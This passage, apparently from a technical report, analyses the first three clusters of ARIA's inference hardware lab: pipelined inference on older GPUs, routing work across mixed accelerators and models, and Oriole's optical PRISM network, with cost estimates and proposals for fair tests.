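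CommonAI could deal with most of this by publishing a plan before each test, with the model, the required speeds, the commercial rival and a date for releasing the results, whatever they are. It could then submit the finished rack to MLPerf's research category or post its AgentX logs. Nvidia's engineers would have good reason to check either one for mistakes, at no cost to CommonAI.

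## Running models on older and mixed chips, the first two clusters

The first two clusters use chips that already exist. Cluster 1, with Quettaflop AI, tests whether cheap or older GPUs can give useful inference when engineers spread a large model over many of them in sequence. Cluster 2, with Callosum, tests whether several kinds of chip working together can outperform a rack of one kind. In both, the unproven part is how the work is divided, so both depend heavily on software.

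### Two ways to split a model

A language model is a stack of layers, and the data for each token passes through them in order. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples has 80 layers. Suppose an engineer has to spread it over four chips.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the chips, so with four chips, each holds a quarter of every layer. All four work on the same layer at once and combine their partial results before continuing. The earlier example of a model on four chips, with 160 exchanges per token, used this method.

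Pipeline parallelism keeps each layer whole on one chip. The first chip holds layers 1 to 20, the second 21 to 40, and so on. Each chip runs its 20 layers and passes the result to the next. The fourth chip produces the next token and sends it back to the first, which starts again. That makes four handovers per token instead of 160. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this size, Llama 3.1-70B, that passes 8,192 numbers from layer to layer for each token. At two bytes per number, a handover carries only about 16 kilobytes per user.

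The pipeline doesn't shorten one user's wait. Each chip takes 8.75 milliseconds to read its share of the weights, and the chips work one after another, so a token takes 35 milliseconds, the same as on a single chip with enough memory. With tensor parallelism, the chips read their shares simultaneously, and a token takes about 10 milliseconds.

A pipeline raises throughput because its chips can process different users' requests at the same time. While the second chip handles one batch of requests, the first can start on another. With four batches in progress, all four chips are busy.

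The links between the chips determine which method produces more. The table assumes 128 users, each with 0.3 gigabytes of cache. The pipeline divides the users into four batches of 32.

| Method | Time per exchange | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 10 microseconds | 66 | 8,450 |
| Pipeline | 10 microseconds | 25 | 3,210 |
| Tensor | 300 microseconds | 16 | 2,080 |
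| Pipeline | 300 microseconds | 24 | 3,120 |

Chips joined by Nvidia's fast links could realistically combine their results in 10 microseconds. Four chips serving 128 users over a 100-gigabit network would need roughly 300 microseconds. The slower network cuts the output of tensor parallelism by three-quarters but hardly affects the pipeline. This matters for cluster 1 because cheap GPUs usually come without fast links.

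Even with good links, tensor parallelism stops helping beyond a certain number of chips. According to *SiPipe* (2025), a paper on pipelined inference, communication becomes a bottleneck beyond four to eight GPUs. Topcu and colleagues simulated two Llama models and concluded that tensor parallelism is better for fast responses and pipelining is better for throughput. The fast-link rows of the table seem to contradict the throughput finding, but they cover decode with small batches, where each chip in the pipeline reads its weights four times to serve all 128 users. In prefill, or with very large batches, arithmetic takes most of the time, so the repeated reads no longer put the pipeline at a disadvantage.

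### How long the chips stand idle

A pipeline takes time to fill and to empty. With three chips and three batches of work, A, B and C, it runs like this:

| Step | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | idle | idle |
| 2 | B | A | idle |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 4 | idle | C | B |
| 5 | idle | idle | C |

Six of the 15 places are idle, or 40%. In general, a pipeline with p stages needs m + p − 1 steps to process m batches. Each chip works for m of those steps and waits for the other p − 1, so the idle share is

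(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With eight stages and eight batches, the chips are idle for 7 of 15 steps, or 47% of the time. With 56 batches, they are idle for 7 of 63 steps, or 11%.

The formula assumes every stage takes equally long. If seven chips take 9 milliseconds to run their layers and an older one takes 12, a batch comes out every 12 milliseconds and the seven faster chips sit idle for part of that time. An engineer can fix this by giving the slow chip fewer layers, though doing so is fiddly.

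The formula suits prefill well, because software can cut a long prompt into chunks and send them down the pipeline one after another. Decode is different, because a batch can't start its next token until the previous one has left the last stage. Eight stages therefore need at least eight batches in circulation to keep every chip busy. With only four, half the chips would be idle at any moment, however long the system ran.

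Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models on scattered computers, points out that dividing work into small batches helps training much more than inference, because memory limits inference. Four gaming cards, each with 24 gigabytes of memory that it reads at 1 terabyte a second, can together hold the 70-gigabyte model and the caches of about 80 users. If the cards process all 80 users as one batch during decode, three of the four are idle at any moment and the system makes about 850 tokens a second. Dividing the users into four batches of 20 keeps every card busy, but each card then reads all its weights to serve 20 users instead of 80. Output rises by only about a quarter, to about 1,050 tokens a second.

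### Results from pipelines and cheap cards

The best recent result for pipelining comes from prefill. LMSYS's *Pipeline Parallelism in SGLang* (2026) reports a test of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, running DeepSeek-V3.1 on Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced computing power that Nvidia made for China. The baseline was eight GPUs using tensor parallelism. The engineers then linked four such groups into a 32-GPU pipeline and fed it prompts in chunks of 12,000 tokens. Throughput rose 3.31-fold, which is 83% of the ideal fourfold gain. By the idle-time formula, idle time alone would account for the other 17% if the four stages processed 14 or 15 chunks.

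This is good evidence that pipelines can process very long prompts efficiently. We can infer little from it about old hardware, because the H20 has plenty of fast memory and the test used tensor parallelism within each group of eight.

Doubleword, an inference company, tested cheap hardware more directly in *Chasing Cheap Tokens*, which compared four RTX 4090 gaming cards with one H100 that cost almost the same to rent. Under 500 simultaneous requests, the four cards produced 23,600 tokens a second and the H100 produced 13,800. The price needed to cover the rent was $0.024 per million output tokens on the gaming cards, 38% less than the $0.039 needed on the H100.

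However, each of these cards ran its own copy of a model small enough to fit in its memory, an arrangement called data parallelism, so they did not form a pipeline and had no data to exchange. Each request therefore ran at the speed of one card. Doubleword adds that work with long prompts and short answers would favour GPUs with more computing power.

The advantage shrinks or disappears when a model is too big for one card. The four-card pipeline above generates about 1,050 tokens a second with the 70-gigabyte model. An H100 that reads memory at 2 terabytes a second generates about 800, but the faster version, which reads 3.35 terabytes a second, would generate about 1,350. By these rough estimates, the faster H100 is the cheaper way to run a large model if renting it costs less than about 1.3 times as much as renting the four cards.

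So Quettaflop has to show something that Doubleword did not. The lab needs to test cluster 1 with a model too large for any one of the GPUs. With a small model, separate copies will probably do better than a pipeline, and the lab will learn nothing about pipelining.

### When a free GPU is too expensive

Old GPUs are cheap to buy but use a lot of electricity for each token. The illustrative rack from earlier makes 20,000 tokens a second for £25.12 an hour, of which £8 is electricity. Suppose a rack of old GPUs draws the same 40 kilowatts and lasts another four years. To match the new rack's cost per token, it would need these speeds:

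| Price of the old rack | Cost per hour | Tokens per second needed | Share of the new rack's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £8.00 | 6,370 | 32% |
| £100,000 | £10.85 | 8,640 | 43% |
| £200,000 | £13.71 | 10,920 | 55% |
| £300,000 | £16.56 | 13,190 | 66% |

If the old GPUs make less than about a third as many tokens per kilowatt as the new ones, they cost more per token to run even if they were free to acquire. This threshold equals electricity's share of the new rack's cost, so it is lower where power is cheap. In Nvidia's November comparison, which used conditions that favoured Vera Rubin, even the GB300 fell far below the threshold, making 9% as many tokens per kilowatt as Vera Rubin.

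The gaming cards do better than this. An RTX 4090 is rated at 450 watts and the most common H100 at 700, so Doubleword's four cards could draw about 2.6 times as much power as the H100 for 1.7 times the output. Each token would take about 50% more electricity, so the cards would produce about two-thirds of the H100's output per kilowatt.

Data centres that already own old GPUs have the strongest reason to be interested in running models on them. They only have to cover the running costs, and software that raised the GPUs' output could keep them useful for a few more years. A buyer who has no GPUs faces a less predictable market, as the rise in H100 rents last winter showed. Where the grid connection is the limit, old GPUs are a poor choice for anyone, because a newer chip would produce more with the same power.

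Small memory is also a problem because a large model has to be split across many cards. The largest model that Topcu and colleagues simulated, Llama 3.1-405B, needs about 405 gigabytes for its weights at one byte each. That takes at least 17 cards with 24 gigabytes each, or about 20 with room for caches. In a plain pipeline, the cards read the weights one after another at 1 terabyte a second, so a user gets a token every 405 milliseconds, or about 2.5 a second, which is slower than many people read.

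The usual remedy is a hybrid like LMSYS's, with tensor parallelism inside each server and a pipeline between servers. If the 20 cards form five groups of four, and an exchange within a group takes 100 microseconds, each user gets about eight tokens a second. Topcu and colleagues also recommend adjusting the mix of the two methods to trade response time against throughput. ARIA's short description of cluster 1 mentions only pipeline parallelism, but I expect the finished rack to use both.

 

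Long pipelines on chips with little memory can work commercially. Groq's chips keep weights in a small amount of very fast on-chip memory, and its systems use large pipelines to serve hundreds of billions of tokens a day. But a rack of second-hand GPUs lacks the custom chips and the fast network that Groq designed to join them.

Breakdowns also matter more in a pipeline, because one failed chip stops every stage. The caches on that chip are lost, so the system has to reprocess those conversations from the start. The earlier 64-chip rack, which lost about 8% of its output to restarts, would lose about 1% if it ran eight pipelines of eight chips, since each crash would stop just one of them. Shorter pipelines reduce these losses, but they need GPUs with enough memory to hold a bigger share of the model.

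Older chips also lose software support. Nvidia's newest programming tools no longer support the V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, so its users have to stay on older versions and adapt new models by hand.

### A fair test for Quettaflop

Little is public about Quettaflop AI beyond its £4.2 million contract and its place on ARIA's list of partners. ARIA describes the hardware as "lower-cost commodity and older GPU hardware", which could mean gaming cards, retired data-centre chips or both. ARIA has not said how many GPUs the cluster will have or what network will connect them.

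Cluster 1 would succeed if it ran a model too big for one of its GPUs, at an acceptable speed, and cost less per million tokens than the best commercial rack, including electricity and breakdowns. It is most likely to succeed at overnight work, such as summarising documents, because each answer can arrive slowly. A second run on the same GPUs with ordinary tensor parallelism would show whether any saving came from Quettaflop's pipeline or just from cheap GPUs.

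Even if the rack did worse than new hardware bought at full price, the result would still be useful if its GPUs earned enough to cover their electricity, because data centres would know when to keep or scrap old machines. I think this outcome is more likely than the rack beating new hardware.

### Separating prefill from decode

Cluster 2 is based on the different demands of prefill and decode. A chip that suits one is partly wasted on the other. An operator can run prefill on one group of chips and send the resulting key-value cache to a second group, which generates the answer.

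Separating the phases helps even if all the chips are identical. At its rated speed, an H100 would need about ten seconds to process an unfamiliar prompt of 140,000 tokens with the 70-billion-weight model. If the same chip is writing answers for 30 other people, they may all have to wait. Topcu and colleagues describe a system, DistServe, that avoids this by running the phases on separate chips. They also describe a cheaper remedy, chunked prefill, in which the chip processes a piece of the prompt, writes some tokens for the waiting users, and then returns to the prompt.

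Moving the cache adds a delay that grows with the length of the prompt. The cache for a two-page letter, assumed to be 0.3 gigabytes, crosses a 400-gigabit network in about 6 milliseconds, which is too short to notice. The cache for the 140,000-token prompt is about 42 gigabytes and takes 0.84 seconds on the same network, or 3.4 seconds on a 100-gigabit one. The system can hide much of this delay by sending each layer's cache as soon as it is ready.

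Keeping both groups busy is harder. Suppose a general-purpose chip spends 1.5 seconds on prefill and 1.5 on decode for each job. A prefill chip and a decode chip would each do their part in one second, and all three chips cost the same.

| Kind of work | Jobs per minute, two general chips | Jobs per minute, one prefill chip and one decode chip |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 40 | 60 |
| Prompts twice as long | 27 | 30 |
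| Answers three times as long | 20 | 20 |

The specialised pair is 50% better when the work suits it, but the whole advantage disappears when answers are three times as long, because the prefill chip then sits idle two-thirds of the time. A large operator can adjust the number of each kind of chip to match its traffic. A single test rack has less room to do that, so CommonAI could make cluster 2 look very good by picking a workload that suits its mix of chips.

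Commercial systems already separate prefill from decode. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes one engine for high-throughput prefill and another for fast decode. It also reports that OpenAI and other leading developers are considering fast-response systems from Cerebras and from Nvidia, which now sells Groq's type of chip. (Lumai, the partner for cluster 4, wants to pair optical prefill with decode on ordinary silicon.) Callosum therefore can't claim much credit for the separation itself, and its contribution would have to be choosing and combining chips better than these companies do.

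### Splitting the layers themselves

An operator can divide the work more finely by splitting each layer of a model into its two main parts. Attention relates each token to the earlier text by reading the user's own cache. The feed-forward network then processes the result using weights that are the same for every user.

The users in a batch share the feed-forward weights, but each needs a separate cache for attention. Attention therefore suits chips with a lot of fast memory, while the feed-forward network suits chips that do arithmetic quickly and can handle large batches. The dimensions that Topcu and colleagues list for Llama 3.1-70B imply that the feed-forward networks hold about 56 billion of its 70 billion weights. Moving those weights to other chips would free most of the memory on the attention chips for caches.

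When attention and feed-forward run on separate chips, data has to cross from one to the other and back in every layer. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 160 crossings per token, as many as tensor parallelism needs. At 100 microseconds each, they would add 16 milliseconds per token. Splitting prefill from decode needs only one large transfer per request. A mixture of accelerators from different suppliers, joined by an ordinary network, could plausibly handle that split, but it would struggle with the one between attention and feed-forward.

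### Giving an agent's easier steps to a smaller model

Callosum works mostly at a higher level, with software that divides a task among different models as well as different chips. Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg founded the company after meeting as PhD students in computational neuroscience at Cambridge. AI Engineer's *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence* (2026), a conference's introduction to a talk by the company, describes how Callosum's platform breaks work into smaller tasks and assigns each to a suitable model and chip within limits on cost, energy and speed. Developers don't have to rewrite their applications. The introduction lists customers' uses in cybersecurity, finance and business automation, and partnerships with the chip companies Cerebras and Rebellions.

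In the talk, Adrian Bertagnoli, a founding engineer at Callosum, presented an agent that navigates websites by looking at them. It combined Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images, with a much larger one, either Kimi K2.5 or one of OpenAI's GPT models. He reported that routing each task to a suitable model improved accuracy, speed and cost.

It is easy to see how this could save money. An agent might take 20 steps to book a train ticket, of which two need careful thought and 18 consist of finding a button or filling in a box. If a small model can do a simple step for a twentieth of the large model's cost, the sums are as follows, with one step on the large model as the unit:

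| Arrangement | Cost of the task |
|---|---|
| Large model for everything, one kind of chip | 20 |
| Large and small models, one kind of chip | 2.9 |
| Large and small models, with the small one on a chip that halves its cost | 2.45 |

The full system costs about an eighth as much as using the large model for everything. Almost all of the saving comes from using a small model for easy steps, which anyone can do on ordinary GPUs. Adding the second kind of chip reduces the cost by a factor of only 1.18. It would save more if it also made the large model cheaper to run.

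Mistakes in routing reduce the saving. If the small model fails at one in ten simple steps and the large model has to redo them, the cost rises from 2.9 to 4.7. Undetected failures are worse, because the agent may go on to book the wrong train. The software that decides where to send each step also has to be cheap and quick. An audience member at the talk asked how it chooses.

### Every new chip needs its own software

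A company that runs four models on one kind of chip has four combinations to tune and test, but with three kinds of chip it could have twelve. Each combination needs a compiler, low-level programs and someone who can work out why an answer is wrong. The company also needs more spares, since a prefill chip can't necessarily replace a broken decode chip. According to NeuronFeed, a directory of startups, Callosum wants to make it easier for its customers to write software for many accelerators.

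AI may reduce this work. *KernelCraft*, a 2026 paper on the publication list of Cheng Zhang, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, presents a benchmark for AI agents that write low-level programs for new hardware. If agents became good at this, adding a chip would take much less engineering time, and startups with unusual chip designs would gain the most.

Gimlet Labs, like Callosum, believes in mixed hardware. In TWIML AI's *Scaling Agentic Inference Across Heterogeneous Compute with Zain Asgar* (2025), Asgar, Gimlet's chief executive, argues that agents use far too many tokens for companies to keep running everything on the most expensive GPUs. Gimlet spreads an agent's work over H100s, older GPUs and ordinary processors, and its software adapts each piece to its chip. Asgar's company sells this approach, so he has the same commercial interest as Callosum. A test by a public lab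 with published costs would be better evidence than either company has offered.

According to NeuronFeed, ARIA and the venture capital firm Plural were among the backers of a $10.25 million funding round that Callosum announced in February 2026. ARIA awarded Callosum the cluster 2 contract directly the next month. ARIA's backing makes an outside check on cluster 2's results more important, although it may have been a grant rather than a purchase of shares, and agencies like ARIA often support the same company twice.

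### What a new scaling law would have to show

In June, ARIA promised that Callosum would "establish a new inference scaling law" in the lab. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much better an AI system becomes as its developers spend more on it. The best-known ones concern training, while a law for inference would relate the quality of answers to the money or computing power spent producing them.

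That is a much bigger claim than saving money. Suppose Callosum's system matches the accuracy of an ordinary one at a third of the cost, whether the budget for a task is 1p, 10p or £1. This would be an excellent product, but its accuracy would improve with spending just as the ordinary system's does. If it instead cost a third as much at 1p, a tenth at 10p and a thirtieth at £1, mixed systems would gain more from each extra pound, and Callosum could fairly speak of a new law. To show this, Callosum would need to fit the formula to results from small budgets, predict the results for larger ones, and check the predictions on several kinds of task.

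ARIA also makes the wrong comparison when it promises "dramatically better cost-performance gains than single-model approaches", because a single-model system is not the same as a single-chip system. In the train-ticket example, Callosum could beat the single model by a factor of eight when its hardware contributed only 18%. Cluster 2 is supposed to test combinations of accelerators, so the important comparison is between running several models on mixed chips and running the same models, with the same routing, on one kind of chip.

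I would call cluster 2 a success if the mixed chips won that comparison by more than the cost of the extra software, on work Callosum had not chosen. A factor of 1.5 would be impressive. If the routing produced most of the gain, Callosum would still have something useful to sell, and buyers would learn that they could get most of the gain without buying new chips.

### What happened to Sequrity.AI

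Sequrity.AI was supposed to help make such comparisons fair, but by late November it had gone from ARIA's list of partners.

The most likely explanation is that Sequrity.AI is closing. Zhang, a founding engineer there, lists the job as ending in April 2026, only a month after ARIA signed the £3.5 million contract. However, co-founder Aaron Zhao's website still listed the role as current in June.

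Sequrity.AI's main product was security software that protects AI agents from malicious instructions, but its founders also had experience relevant to a hardware lab. Zhao leads a research group at Imperial that works on efficient AI and has built an open accelerator design called PLENA. Zhang, Zhao and others also wrote a paper on using a model's answers to identify the hardware and software it runs on, which could help a buyer check what a supplier is really providing.

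They also had a link to CommonAI through Robert Mullins, who is apparently one of the people behind it. He supervised Zhao's doctorate at Cambridge and has written papers with both Zhao and Zhang. Such connections are common in British AI hardware research, which is a small field, but this one means the partner helping with the benchmarks was closer to CommonAI than its separate name suggested.

ARIA has not announced who took over the benchmarking or what happened to the rest of the £3.5 million. Some of the work could continue at Imperial, where the Scaling Compute programme sponsors Zhang's research.

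## Connecting chips with optical switches, the third cluster

Cluster 3 uses ordinary GPUs but changes the network between them. Oriole Networks, a London company, is supplying PRISM, a system that replaces electronic switches with optical paths. AMD is supplying the GPUs and processors. The lab wants to find out whether this reduces the time the chips spend waiting for each other's data.

### From light to electricity and back

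Chips that run a large model together exchange data at every layer. Over longer distances the data travels as light through glass fibre, but the switches along the way are electronic. Each switch turns the light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet, stores the packet if its exit is busy, and turns the signals back into light for the next stretch of fibre.

Each of these stops, or hops, takes time and power. A hop adds tens or hundreds of nanoseconds, according to *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022), Google's account of its own optical switches, whereas light crosses a metre of fibre in about 5 nanoseconds. Large clusters need several layers of switches because each switch has a limited number of ports. In *Sirius* (2020), a paper on a Microsoft project, Ballani, Costa and colleagues calculated that a direct link between two machines used 50 watts per terabit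 per second, while a four-layer network for more than 65,000 machines used up to 487 watts. Newer equipment is more efficient, but extra layers still add to power use, delay and cost.

### Setting up a path of light

An optical switch redirects light without reading it, which avoids the conversions. However, there is no practical way to store much data as light, so a packet can't wait inside the switch for a busy exit. The path has to be free before the data leaves. Engineers call a reserved path a circuit, and Ottino, Benjamin and Zervas (2022), in *RAMP*, a design from University College London (UCL), describe how a network sets one up:

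1. A chip asks to send data to another chip.
2. A controller reserves a path, a colour of light and a time slot.
3. The hardware switches to the new path, and no data can flow until it finishes.
4. The sender transmits, and the light goes straight to the receiver.
5. The controller gives the path to the next pair of chips.

Google's Palomar switch tilts tiny mirrors to connect any of 136 inputs to any of 136 outputs. Changing a path takes milliseconds, so the switch suits connections that stay in place for a long time, such as those between racks during a training run. By 2022 Google had used switches of this kind in its data centres for nearly a decade. In its 4,096-chip TPU v4 system, the optical switches also route connections around failed units, according to *TPU v4* (2023).

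A faster method routes light by its colour. A device called a grating sends each colour that enters a port to a different exit, so a sender can choose the destination by changing the colour of its laser. The grating has no moving parts and uses no power. Off-the-shelf tunable lasers can take milliseconds to change colour, but Ballani and colleagues built a laser chip that does it in less than one nanosecond.

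### How switching time affects a link

A circuit carries no data while it is changing, so the share of time it spends on useful work is

transfer time ÷ (transfer time + switching time)

A message of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) takes about 82 nanoseconds to send at 400 gigabits a second. With a 5-nanosecond switch, the link is in use for 82 of every 87 nanoseconds, or 94% of the time. With a 10-microsecond switch, it is in use for less than 1%. The table adds two larger transfers from the previous section:

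| Data sent before each switch | Transfer time | 5 ns switch | 10 ns switch | 10 µs switch | 10 ms switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KiB | 82 ns | 94% | 89% | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| 512 KiB (pipeline handover for 32 users) | 10.5 µs | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 42 GB (cache for a 140,000-token prompt) | 0.84 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Mirrors are therefore fast enough to send a large cache from a prefill chip to a decode chip. They can also handle small messages if the same chips stay connected, as neighbours in a pipeline do. Fast switching is most useful when the destinations keep changing, as in mixture-of-experts models. If CommonAI tests PRISM only on a model with fixed connections, it will learn little about the fast switching that makes PRISM unusual.

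### From UCL to PRISM

Oriole grew out of more than a decade of research at UCL by George Zervas and his group. He co-founded the company in 2023 and is its chief technology officer. By spring 2026 it had raised $35 million, according to Gazettabyte, a news site about optical communications. One investor, Plural, has also backed Callosum, the partner for cluster 2.

PRISM has three main parts. A network card in each server can send 800 gigabits a second. A module plugged into the card contains the tunable laser and selects the fibre. The fibres lead to a box of gratings with no electronics inside. Zervas told Gazettabyte in 2025 that the fibre determines which rack receives the data, and the colour of the light determines which machine within the rack. PRISM sends data in windows of 100 nanoseconds and takes 10 nanoseconds to switch.

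Packets can't wait inside the network, so they wait in the sender's memory. The UCL group developed two ways to decide when each sender may transmit. The first is for regular exchanges, such as those in which every chip contributes to a shared result. Because the pattern is known in advance, RAMP converts it directly into colours, paths and time slots that never clash, and the chips can transmit without sending a request first.

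The second is for unpredictable traffic. *PULSE* (Benjamin, Gerard and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheduling chip for 64 machines. The machines send their requests ahead of time, and the scheduler plans a round of six 20-nanosecond slots. Its clock cycle is 2.3 nanoseconds, so it can make about 48 passes through the requests while the previous round is running. Requests that fail go into the next round. In simulations, the network delivered about 90% of its maximum throughput with an average delay of around a microsecond, not counting travel time. A few small packets waited about 120 microseconds when the network was busy. Such delays matter in inference because the chips can't combine their results until the last piece arrives.

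Microsoft's Sirius has no scheduler. Each machine connects to every other in a fixed rotation, and data may travel through a third machine to reach its destination. Ottino and colleagues consider this approach unsuitable for large or uneven flows.

### Keeping the clocks in step

A receiver also has to match its timing to the start of each incoming bit. On a permanent link it does this once, but on a switched link the next signal may come from a different machine and arrive slightly early or late. Commercial receivers need at least 100 nanoseconds to adjust. A 64-byte packet takes only 20 nanoseconds to send at 25.6 gigabits a second, so a link that switched after every packet would carry data less than 17% of the time, even with a 1-nanosecond optical switch.

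Clark, Cletheroe and colleagues at UCL and Microsoft found a way round this in *Synchronous subnanosecond clock and data recovery* (2020). All the machines receive the same clock signal, and each sender stores a small timing correction for every receiver. The sender applies the correction before transmitting, so its bits arrive in step with the receiver's clock. This cut the adjustment time to less than 0.625 nanoseconds.

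The corrections need regular updates because heat changes how long light takes to travel through fibre. Warming 2 kilometres of fibre by 1°C shifts the arrival time by about 80 trillionths of a second, or roughly two bits at the speed Clark and colleagues used. Their system ran without errors for 48 hours, even when they turned off the laboratory's air conditioning. However, according to the survey *Optical Switching Data Center Networks* (2023), adjusting the timing for every packet takes extra time at the sender, which could cancel some of the gain.

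RAMP's design uses the same approach to timing. Oriole says PRISM keeps its modules synchronised when paths change, but has not disclosed how.

### What researchers have built

The largest networks in this research exist only in simulation:

| Work | Built | Simulated or calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Sirius (Ballani and colleagues) | Four machines, switching in 3.84 ns on 50-gigabit channels | A data-centre network using up to 74–77% less power than an electronic one |
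| Timing corrections (Clark and colleagues) | Two senders and one receiver at 25.6 gigabits a second | Effect on the use of a data-centre network |
| PULSE (Benjamin and colleagues) | No network or scheduling chip | A 64-machine scheduler, in a design for up to 4,096 machines |
| RAMP (Ottino and colleagues) | No complete network | 65,536 machines, each sending 12.8 terabits a second |

UCL has also tested a light source that changes colour quickly in the lab. *SWIFT* (Gerard, Parsonson and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that uses two lasers in turn, so that one can change colour while the other transmits. Fast optical gates switched between them in under 0.9 nanoseconds. The design supports 122 colours, and the team tested the 21 most difficult.

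These experiments show that the main ideas work separately. PRISM has to combine them in a product with many more machines and much faster links. Its 10-nanosecond switching is slower than the best laboratory results, which may be a sensible compromise for mass-produced equipment. By spring 2026 PRISM was running in test environments, and Oriole was preparing a trial with a full rack of AMD hardware.

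In simulations, exchanges between chips finished 7.6 to 171 times faster on RAMP than on other networks, and training a large language model was 1.3 to 16 times faster. But each simulated machine could send 16 times as much data per second as PRISM's network card, so buyers shouldn't expect similar gains from PRISM.

### Oriole's three big numbers

In June, Oriole Networks announced in *Oriole to Deploy World’s First AI System with Pure Photonic Network* (2026) that PRISM cuts a network core's power use by 81% and GPU idle time from 60% to less than 1%.

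Oriole Networks' *PRISM* (2025) compares two designs for a cluster of about 32,000 machines, and the 81% power saving comes from that comparison. The figure is plausible because the new design removes the core switches and the equipment that converts their signals. However, the 81% applies only to the core of the network. If the core used 10% of a cluster's power, the saving would be about 8% of the total. The lab's cluster will probably be far smaller than the one in the comparison, so its saving could be quite different.

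Cutting idle time from 60% to 1% would make the GPUs about 2.5 times as productive, if nothing else limited their output. The 60% may come from research on training, since Oriole's 2025 paper puts the share of training time lost to network delays at 40–60% with around 128 machines. An inference cluster could lose much less, and Oriole has not published measurements from one.

Oriole's chief executive, James Regan, also compared PRISM's 10 nanoseconds with the 250-nanosecond delay of a fast Broadcom switch, according to Fierce Network's *Oriole Networks pushes pure photonic networking for AI data centers*. The 10 nanoseconds covers only the time PRISM takes to change a path, and the data also has to get through the network cards and the fibre. Oriole gives a chip-to-chip figure of 180 nanoseconds for its next product.

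Even if PRISM saved 240 nanoseconds on every exchange, it would cut the earlier four-chip system's time per token by less than 0.4%. That system makes 160 exchanges per token, so it would save 38 microseconds out of about 10,350. To make a noticeable difference, PRISM would have to gain far more by avoiding queues or by connecting many more chips.

### One accelerator the size of a building

ARIA hopes that cluster 3 will lead to a data centre that works as "a single, tightly coupled accelerator". Faster communication would help more with a large number of chips. If engineers could spread the 70-gigabyte model over 1,000 chips, each reading 2 terabytes a second, each chip would read its share in 35 microseconds. With 160 exchanges of 10 microseconds, a token would take 1.635 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on communication. Cutting each exchange to 1 microsecond would reduce the total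 to 0.195 milliseconds, making the system 8.4 times as fast, compared with 1.16 times for the four-chip system.

This example is generous, since few models divide neatly into 1,000 pieces and combining 1,000 partial results takes longer than combining four. Serving a single user this way would also be expensive, because the system would use 250 times as many chips as the four-chip one to run about 50 times as fast.

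PRISM's 800-gigabit card is too slow for this job. The links between GPUs inside an Nvidia A100 server are already three times as fast, at 2.4 terabits a second, according to Ottino and colleagues. In March, Oriole Networks announced a faster product, PRISM Ultra, with 51.2 terabits a second per chip. It would connect 1,000 chips directly and up to a million by passing data through one intermediate chip. Oriole has not given a release date, so ARIA's vision depends on a product that cluster 3 will not test.

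### What could go wrong

Inference makes scheduling harder. Zervas told Gazettabyte that mixture-of-experts models produce unpredictable traffic, more like the traffic in an ordinary cloud data centre. If many tokens need the same expert at once, their data has to queue for the chip that holds that expert, and a faster switch wouldn't remove the queue. The PULSE scheduler could run on RAMP's network, but only by limiting which racks each transmitter could reach, which would reduce the capacity between machines. Ottino and colleagues were still developing a replacement in 2022.

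Optical losses limit the size of a network. Some UCL designs split a signal between all the receivers, so with 64 receivers each gets at most one sixty-fourth of the light. Amplifiers can restore the brightness but add noise. PRISM's gratings waste less light because they send each colour to one exit. But Urata and colleagues listed losses of up to 6 decibels for switching by colour, which can leave only about a quarter of the light. Google's mirrors let through at least 63%.

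Google and Microsoft also disagree about how long gratings will remain useful. Urata and colleagues argued that a grating's fixed colour channels restrict future link speeds, whereas mirrors work with any colour. Ballani and colleagues thought operators could keep the same gratings through several generations of equipment. If Google is right, PRISM customers might have to replace their gratings, which are meant to be permanent, to get faster links.

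Removing the switches eliminates some possible faults, and Oriole says every machine has several paths to every other. But the network then depends more on its lasers and shared clock. A laser that drifts to the wrong colour could send data to the wrong machine. Chips will also still fail. If each of 1,000 chips crashed once a month, as in the earlier example, a data centre working as one accelerator would stop about every 43 minutes unless it could carry on without the failed chip.

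Software is a more immediate problem. AI programs use standard libraries to exchange data between GPUs, and Oriole is writing a plugin that directs this traffic to PRISM. If the plugin works well, customers won't have to rewrite their programs. But the largest cloud companies have their own network protocols, and Zervas expects to work with each company separately. An Ethernet gateway lets customers install PRISM in one part of a data centre and keep their existing network elsewhere.

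### Rivals with more money

The big suppliers are also putting more optics into their networks. Broadcom and Nvidia have begun building optical connections into electronic switches, which saves power while keeping the packet switching that customers know. Gazettabyte's *Lumentum's optical circuit switch for AI data centres* describes a 300-port mirror switch from Lumentum, which sells components to much of the optical industry. Coherent is developing PhotonLink, which could add $30 billion to its potential market by 2030, according to *Coherent targets next phase of AIDC connectivity with PhotonLink* (Tomás, 2026).

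Other startups are competing with Oriole for customers. Lightmatter, an American company, promoted optical links for prefill in an August talk, Madhavan's *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026). Salience Labs, a British maker of optical switches, raised $125 million in October, more than three times Oriole's total in the spring. *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AMD's venture fund is among the company's investors. AMD's work on cluster 3 is a useful endorsement of Oriole, but AMD hasn't committed to a single optical supplier.

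Oriole calls cluster 3 its "first commercial deployment". But ARIA is funding the integration and testing, so the cluster is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would pay. Oriole plans a wider launch in 2027.

### A fair test for PRISM

CommonAI can make a cleaner comparison here than in the first two clusters. It can run a model on the AMD GPUs with PRISM, then replace PRISM with a good electronic network of the same speed and run the model again. It should use a large mixture-of-experts model and test it under uneven demand. CommonAI should report the cost per token, how long the slowest responses take, the time GPUs spend waiting and the power used by the whole system, including the lasers and network cards.

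The size of the cluster matters just as much, and neither ARIA nor Oriole has announced it. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chip handles 102.4 terabits a second, enough for 128 GPUs at 800 gigabits each. A cluster smaller than that needs only one such switch, so it can't show the benefit of removing several layers of switches. In a single rack, PRISM will probably work but beat a good electronic switch by only a little.

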